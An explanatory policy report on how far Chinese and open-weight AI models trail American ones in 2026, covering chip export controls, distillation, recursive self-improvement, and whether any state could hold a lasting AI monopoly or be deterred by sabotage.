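Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined many tests into one index and used it to measure how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average lag was four months. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was clearly better, because scores contain random error. If it had required the open model to score higher, the average would have been six months. The open models were 8 points behind on the index, about the difference between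 OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and his co-authors used a different method in *How far behind are open models* (2026). They measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold on a test, such as 50 per cent, and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. They collected about 110 measurements from 17 tests.

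Two government institutes, CAISI in the US and AISI in Britain, compared individual Chinese models with older American ones. CAISI's results are in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and AISI's, which cover only hacking, are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, compared scores on one test, LiveBench, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch, gives a separate estimate for hacking.

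| Published in 2026 | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Tveit Ihle and colleagues | Open-weight and closed models on 17 tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on a broad index | 4 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best public American models | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
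| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4–7 months |
| October | The Straits Times, on Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the best American model on LiveBench | 3% of the score |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models on hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80. An index that relied heavily on the mathematics problems would make the two models look almost equal.

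Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent has a similar weakness. DeepSeek scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's score was about 3 per cent lower, but it missed about 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's model. Neither figure shows how many months DeepSeek is behind. The gap in scores had been 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). The narrowing may reflect real progress, but scores also bunch together as models approach a test's maximum. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by one set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular era.

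Whether developers could have seen the test questions matters even more. Tveit Ihle says in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* that Chinese laboratories seem to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on one private test and a year on another. But it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new set of office tasks that it couldn't have trained on.

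Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can lower the scores if they set the models up incorrectly. OpenAI has had access to part of one private mathematics test, which may have helped its models pass thresholds early.

Comparisons of publicly released models leave out those that laboratories withhold from the public. On a test of exploiting flaws in a web browser's code, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 41 per cent, and Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57 per cent. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell how much withheld models change the gap.

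Several of these estimates use open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones. In the spring of 2026 this made little difference. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2. Tveit Ihle and colleagues also got basically the same results for the period since mid-2024 when they counted only Chinese open models. Open-weight models would no longer be a good stand-in if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models or an American company released an open model better than the Chinese ones.

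The date of a comparison also matters, because the gap is smallest when the follower releases a model and then grows until its next release. Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth place in two months didn't mean that the model got worse.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected a gap of up to nine months, assuming further trouble with distillation. The article also cites an Epoch gap of six to seven months "in intelligence", which appears to be the October figure for hacking alone. Its best evidence is the Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so these scores aren't comparable with those from the summer.

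Chinese models were probably about half a year behind in mid-2026, and further behind on unfamiliar tasks. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is less clear. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025, though it warned that its results don't cover other abilities or show whether Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's leap. Tveit Ihle and his co-authors found that the overall gap had grown since R1.

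### Each rule and the way around it

The United States first banned sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. About a month later, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, designed to stay within the limits. The US government banned those too in 2023, and Nvidia responded with three weaker chips, the most powerful being the H20, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia to delay launch of AI chip in China, say sources* (2023).

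By then Chinese companies were also using American chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about 3 GW of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it served Chinese companies such as ByteDance. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. In May the Trump administration said it would drop the rule, and it never enforced it.

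Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence, and in July it agreed to grant licences. Beijing then warned Chinese companies against buying the chip, citing security and quality. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Shipments under those licences remained limited.

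American officials were mostly responding to Chinese access to chips rather than to new Chinese models. The 2022 controls preceded ChatGPT, the 2023 ban covered chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rule, and the diffusion rule came out a week before R1. R1 may have contributed to the H20 ban, which came less than three months later.

### Smuggled and rented chips

American prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, of helping send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* values the allegedly smuggled servers at $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company also under suspicion, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

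Some restricted chips reached Chinese users. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

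Renting remote access to chips may matter more for China than smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The Commerce Department tried to close this route on 16 November 2026 with a new rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. Operators must check who owns their customers. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those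 used by online shops.

Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence as well, because the department thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted there. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what the department asks for.

DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. Under the 750-chip limit, the same training run would take 155 days. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed about three times as much computation as V3, so training it would take well over a year at the same efficiency. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run experiments or adapt an existing model, but it would struggle to train a flagship.

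The rule took effect on 19 November. Operators already serving Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will judge each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

A scandal probably affected the timing. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports linked him to a former Megaspeed executive suspected of spying for China. Officials were already facing criticism for failing to act against Megaspeed and had been studying limits on remote access before the scandal.

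### Learning from American models and research

Distillation saves laboratories some of the compute that chip controls make scarce. It helps mainly with *post-training*, in which developers improve how a model handles particular tasks, and doesn't replace *pretraining*, the much larger computation that gives a model its basic abilities. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese laboratories try to catch up in post-training because they are short of chips, allegedly using data taken from American systems.

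In September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that its K3 model's gains came from distillation and credits changes to its architecture. Both companies could be partly right, since a better architecture and training on better answers improve a model in different ways.

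Distillation can copy only what the stronger model outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so weak at hacking. A plausible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer useful answers to copy.

American companies now try to detect suspicious accounts, and they hide more of their models' reasoning. These defences work best if every leading company adopts them. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began using answers from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

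Stronger defences against distillation would remove one way of catching up, but laboratories could still read published research and study open-weight models. DeepSeek explained how it trained R1, and any competitor, Chinese or American, could use the method. A rival's success can also show that an approach works before anyone publishes the details. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, yet DeepSeek reached a similar level in about four months.

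### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The clearest signs that these measures affect Chinese laboratories come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source said that better defences against distillation had helped delay it, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

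The rule took effect only that month, so it can't explain why training was already behind schedule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation affect some Chinese laboratories more quickly because they disrupt post-training between major releases. Limits on rented compute would matter more for the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes the model as good as ones three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the chip shortage may have encouraged a more efficient design, though developers with plenty of chips also want cheaper models.

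Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its compute and prefers providers abroad. A person who knows its operations said that chips in China couldn't make up for losing all its foreign providers, and that the time between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Its next major release, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot was looking for chips to rent in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

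Slower releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's models are always four months behind at release, and American models improve steadily. If the laboratory releases a model every six months, the gap grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every twelve months, the gap grows to sixteen months and averages ten. Other Chinese laboratories would release models during some of these intervals, so the national gap would grow by less.

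### Whether the controls preserve the American lead

Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks China's progress casts doubt on whether the US can keep its technological supremacy in AI over the long term. In his report, he also questions whether the controls are useful. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, yet 17 months later the company released what CAISI judged was probably the world's most capable open-weight model. Chinese developers of open models also caught up with their foreign counterparts while the controls were in force. Tveit Ihle and colleagues found that before July 2024 the best Chinese open models trailed closed models by notably more than the best open models overall did, and that the two gaps have been basically the same since then.

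But this progress doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because China might have progressed faster without them. The controls also had many gaps. Between 2022 and 2026, Chinese laboratories could at various times buy H800s, H20s and H200s, and they could rent better chips abroad. Their progress under these partial restrictions doesn't show what they could do without American chips.

Chinese developers' reported troubles suggest that access to chips did matter. In June 2025, two months after the H20 ban, The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* reported that a lack of Nvidia chips was holding up a planned DeepSeek model. But it also said that the company's founder was unhappy with the model's performance, so chips may not have been the only problem. That August, DeepSeek postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips,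 according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

The controls have probably kept China somewhat further behind than it would have been without them, but nobody has measured by how much. The November rule may provide a better test, if Washington enforces it and grants few licences.

### Whether the controls make China self-reliant

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry and send Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Baidu placed a large order with Huawei in 2023, before the second round of controls, because it expected to lose access to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek has since begun adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend processors, and Zhipu also works with Huawei.

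China wanted self-sufficiency in chips before the United States restricted any AI chip. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Made in China 2025 covered semiconductors the following year. But the fund's third and largest round, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), came in May 2024, after the first two sets of US controls. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy, as AlphaGo may have strengthened China's AI plan.

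Loosening the controls didn't reverse that policy. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. Chinese officials may have wanted to protect Huawei's market regardless of the controls, or they may have concluded from earlier American bans that they shouldn't rely on a supply Washington could cut off. If the bans were the reason, the controls changed Chinese policy in a way that later concessions couldn't easily undo.

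China wants to replace Nvidia's chips but may not be able to make enough of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China had about 15 per cent, though that count covered only a small part of the world's AI chips. Both figures are more than a year old, and Huawei has been trying to expand production since then.

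The gap per chip is also large. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. By those figures, China would need about 18 to 25 Huawei chips to match one Rubin, and more in practice because larger groups of chips lose time exchanging data. Rubin also has twice as much memory and can read from it about five times as fast.

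The controls can therefore slow Chinese laboratories now and still help Chinese chipmakers later. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China's technology policy, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers' systems. He expects the answer to differ between companies, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while others already train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

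## Whether any state could keep highly capable AI to itself

To hold a lasting monopoly, the leading state would have to keep widening its lead rather than just maintain it, or stop its rivals from catching up. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up its own development, but probably not yet by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The estimates are rough, though, and one plausible change to them reverses that result.

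### The case for a monopoly

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for their owner to dominate the world. According to a 2020 blog summary of the book, he thought a lead of months might be enough to gain one. He also expected machine intelligence to grow ever faster after a certain point, which made the leading project more likely to gain such an advantage even if the *takeoff*, his term for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, was not fast.

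Kokotajlo (2019), who later led the AI Futures Project, considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate, whether or not it used it, at over 30 per cent. Within months he found an important flaw in one of his key arguments, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

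For one state to gain a lasting monopoly in this way, four things would have to happen:

1. It controls most of the compute that the best models need.
2. It keeps those models, and the methods behind them, from its rivals.
3. AI systems do enough of its research to widen its lead.
4. It uses the lead to stop its rivals before they catch up.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues in detail that compute can secure a lead. It cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic argues that more compute also leads to better algorithms, because laboratories find them by running experiments. It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.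 This is less than a monopoly, and the company rejects the idea that one side could reach a point where it has won for good.

Keeping a model unreleased can make even a short lead useful. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, who had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government with sole access to such a model could have used that month to break into other countries' systems. But keeping the model unreleased didn't stop OpenAI from matching one of its main test results within about a month.

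The hope or fear that a lead could become permanent rests mainly on recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working day and night, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the leader would get through a decade of AI development in a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

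Dario Amodei first saw AI-led AI research as a possible source of American advantage, but later wanted to limit it. In January 2025 he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip controls might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models, at least for a time, and that AI-led research might then make their lead durable. By September 2026 he believed that such research was already making AI advance "drastically faster" and that companies had to slow down. In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while keeping export controls. If American laboratories obeyed such limits, they would give up the process most likely to make their lead permanent, and the lead would depend more on keeping chips from China.

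### How a six-month gap could grow

Suppose the best American models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and Chinese models reach each level six months later. The gap is then 7.5 points. If AI-led research doubles the pace in both countries, the same six-month lag becomes a 15-point gap. That is a large gap, close to the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

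But the gap stays at six months only if each country speeds up when its own models reach a certain level. The leader then has six months of faster progress before the follower speeds up too. If both speed up on the same day, the gap stays at 7.5 points, which the follower covers in only three months.

| What happens to the pace | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries gain 15 points a year | 7.5 | 6 |
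| Both double their pace on the same day | 7.5 | 3 |
| Each doubles its pace on reaching the same level | 15 | 6 |
| Only the leader doubles its pace, for a year | 22.5 | 9 |

The leader therefore gains most if the acceleration comes from a model that only it can use. If it comes from a published method, or from a model available to researchers in both countries, the follower's lag may shrink. Even if only the leader accelerates, the follower reaches the leader's old levels nine months late. For a monopoly to last years, the leader would have to keep accelerating while the follower didn't.

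### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Tom Cunningham works at METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. They examine whether AI progress could keep getting faster without more researchers or compute, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee it, because ideas may become harder to find as quickly as AI becomes better at finding them.

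Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

*Efficiency* here means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so efficiency rises in proportion to effort (a return to research of 1). They estimate that a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch AI's capability index. On these figures, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research more than about 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, seven points roughly triple research productivity, which is enough for the next tripling of efficiency.

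The economists estimated how close AI is to this threshold from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They assumed that AI had given no clear boost in February 2025. A fourfold boost over the 16 points gained since then comes to about 9 per cent a point. AI would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive over those 16 points to meet the 15 per cent threshold.

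Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, although the effect is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which supports their conclusion. But they may have assumed too low a rate of efficiency improvement. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole of AI development. If that is right and research effort has only tripled each year, the return to research rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

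Other evidence from 2026 shows that AI does more of the research than before, but not how much faster research goes as a result. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies reported all these figures themselves, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

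A shortage of compute could hold back even excellent AI researchers, because they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A shortage would affect China more than the United States, so it could preserve an American lead even while slowing AI-led research.

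Cunningham and colleagues also expect any acceleration to begin with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A state might then lead by a wide margin in finding software flaws but by much less in running factories or planning military operations. Cunningham and colleagues still warn that a small technical lead could give a company or country a large advantage in power.

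Amodei's statement that AI has advanced much faster since the summer doesn't contradict their result. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, distinguishes fast progress from progress that feeds on itself. More money and chips can produce the first without the second. He measures the second with a single number:

R = share of a gain that reaches the next system × boost to research ÷ growth in difficulty

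Each improvement leads to larger ones later when R is above 1, but the effect fades when R is below 1. For example, suppose an advance could raise research productivity by 12 per cent, but only three quarters of that boost, or 9 per cent, remains after testing and training. If further progress becomes 10 per cent harder, R is 0.9. Even if R starts above 1, research can become so difficult that R falls below 1, which would end the acceleration before the leader had gained enough to dominate.

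In the same model, a leading state that depended on outside ideas could lose its acceleration by keeping its discoveries to itself. Laboratories learn from one another's papers and software and hire one another's staff. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 by itself and gains 0.4 from the other's work. Together they reach 1.1, which is high enough for their improvements to build on one another. If one of them cut all these links to protect its secrets, it would fall back to 0.7. Burtsev doesn't estimate the real values.

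### How followers catch up

A rival's success shows that something is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for the Soviet Union, and published methods often explain how to do it. Researchers take further knowledge with them when they change jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a secret American project to build superintelligence would need many Chinese nationals among its top researchers. Washington could exclude them to protect its secrets, but the project would lose much of its talent.

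Theft can close the gap faster than any of these. A model's *weights* are its trained parameters, so anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying for the research or training. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or the iPhone's software would be enough to let someone spy on most AI companies' projects. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to lead, warned in 2024 that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically handing them to China.

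A rival that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run the model and more research to build the next one. But recursive self-improvement makes the weights more valuable. If the leader's best AI does most of the leader's research, a rival that steals the weights can use the same AI for its own research, though it can run only as many copies as its chips allow.

Even without theft, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls as methods improve. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. It can match the leader's present model once it has become ten times as efficient as the leader is today:

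years to catch up = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

This takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and about 1.3 years if it rises sixfold. The follower gets there sooner if it also buys more chips. The last column below assumes the follower's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's supply of AI chips.

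| Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's compute stays the same | Follower's compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Ability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency.
- Both countries start out equally efficient and use the same share of their compute for their best model.
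- The follower goes on finding or learning better methods at the stated rate.
- The follower doesn't steal or distil the leader's models, and the leader doesn't interfere.

The assumption about better methods is the most doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that estimates pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If a follower with little compute gets only the slower rate, it needs 5.7 years instead of 2.1. This would support Anthropic's view that a laboratory needs plenty of compute to benefit fully from better algorithms.

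In all these cases, the follower reaches only the level the leader has today, and by then the leader has moved on. In mid-2026 Chinese models were about half a year behind, a shorter lag than in most of these cases. Distillation and rented chips may explain part of the difference, or the two countries' laboratories may be closer in the compute they use for each model than the national totals suggest.

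### Turning a lead into power

A leader that could stop its rivals during those months or years wouldn't have to rely on research alone to stay ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of military advantage. A state with the smaller advantage could cripple another country's infrastructure through a sudden cyberattack but would still have to fear that country's nuclear weapons. The greater advantage, which they call a *strategic monopoly*, would also let the state escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down the missiles.

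To dominate its rivals militarily, the leading state would need large numbers of sensors, interceptors or weapons as well as a superior model, and AI might shorten the design work much more than the construction. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the education writer Stefan Bauschard objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a modest lead in models would become military domination, or why models should matter more than manufacturing, energy and alliances.

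The political scientist Jeffrey Ding raises a broader objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power mainly by spreading through an economy, which takes decades and requires many people with ordinary engineering skills. The country that invents it, or leads its most glamorous industry, doesn't necessarily benefit most. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine production across more industries and became the stronger economy. On this view, a country that alone had the best AI for a year or two would gain little lasting power from it.

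Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, which would favour the United States. Others expect the opposite in AI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says China is most likely to dominate in applications, because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing and can override objections about lost jobs. Anthropic likewise accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

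Ding's historical cases apply less well to abilities that are useful before they spread widely. An intelligence agency can use a hacking model as soon as it has one, and Anthropic thinks a government could start using some new military capabilities within weeks. But a short monopoly on hacking falls far short of control of the world economy.

RAND, an American research institute, describes a *decisive economic advantage*, in which a country with an early lead in AGI uses the technology throughout its economy, reinvests the gains in better AI and so pulls further ahead. A temporary lead could then become lasting without any attack on a rival. The leader would have to adopt AI quickly as well as invent it, so a country that had the best model but blocked new data centres, or whose companies were slow to use the model, could waste its lead.

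### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if a state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that such a project threatens rivals because the state can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it loses control. In their view, a state that expected sabotage wouldn't try.

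They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could choose from increasingly aggressive measures:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the messages of a laboratory's staff |
| Covert sabotage | Tampering with training so that the finished model performs badly |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power |
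| Physical attack | Firing missiles at the data centre |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state leading in AI couldn't protect itself. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Putting them underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage them. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear which acts would provoke which response, agree not to fortify data centres, build them far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs consumer services.

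If mutual deterrence works, no state can gain a lasting monopoly on highly capable AI by openly racing for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up, but considers it implausible that sabotage would stop AI progress permanently. It also warns of military escalation. This risk would grow if laboratories learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, because a rival could then stop them only by threatening missile strikes.

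Deterrence also requires each state to know what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rival AI projects among the problems that have no simple technical solution. A data centre that trains a new chatbot can look much like one that runs automated AI researchers. In Burtsev's model, research can become self-reinforcing before anyone can see progress accelerate, so even a well-informed rival might notice too late. Fudenberg and Koh give the delay between building a capability and deploying it as a reason restraint is hard to sustain, and a state relying on sabotage would face the same delay.

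It is also unclear which advance should provoke an attack, because researchers already use AI to build better AI and their reliance on it grows gradually. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, which is close to what MAIM is meant to prevent. Beijing publicly complained about his proposals to contain China, and Xi visited Washington less than two weeks later. This suggests that neither government has announced a line that the other must not cross, though it doesn't refute the theory, since any covert sabotage would have stayed secret.

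Secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that can pass for ordinary faults, which are common in training runs. A laboratory that blames a failed run on a bug will try again. To deter it, the attacker would have to reveal the attack, which would invite retaliation.

### How belief in a monopoly affects the race

The prospect of a monopoly can influence governments even if no state could achieve one. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, states have more reason to race when they expect the winner to take more. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders who expect a permanent winner might accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

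The clearest example of this belief in a public decision came in September 2026, when Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins." He had opposed regulation long before, so the belief may have supported his decision without causing it.

Chinese officials can react to a winner-takes-all AI race even if they don't believe in one. In September China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR, in an article on KPBS, that each country wants to make sure the other can't control a technology it depends on. China has enough reason to build its own chips if it fears losing access, whether or not its leaders want superintelligence.

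Anthropic argues that an American lead of 12 to 24 months would prevent a neck-and-neck race and give companies and governments more room for precautions. It also describes 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. These claims create a problem for those who want a large lead for the sake of safety, because they also alert Chinese officials that China may have little time left to catch up. Those officials could respond by spending more, stealing more or preparing sabotage, or, if catching up already seemed hopeless, by seeking talks.

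A government that expected its rival to match any new model within a year or two would have less to gain from being first, and so less reason to risk a disaster to get there.
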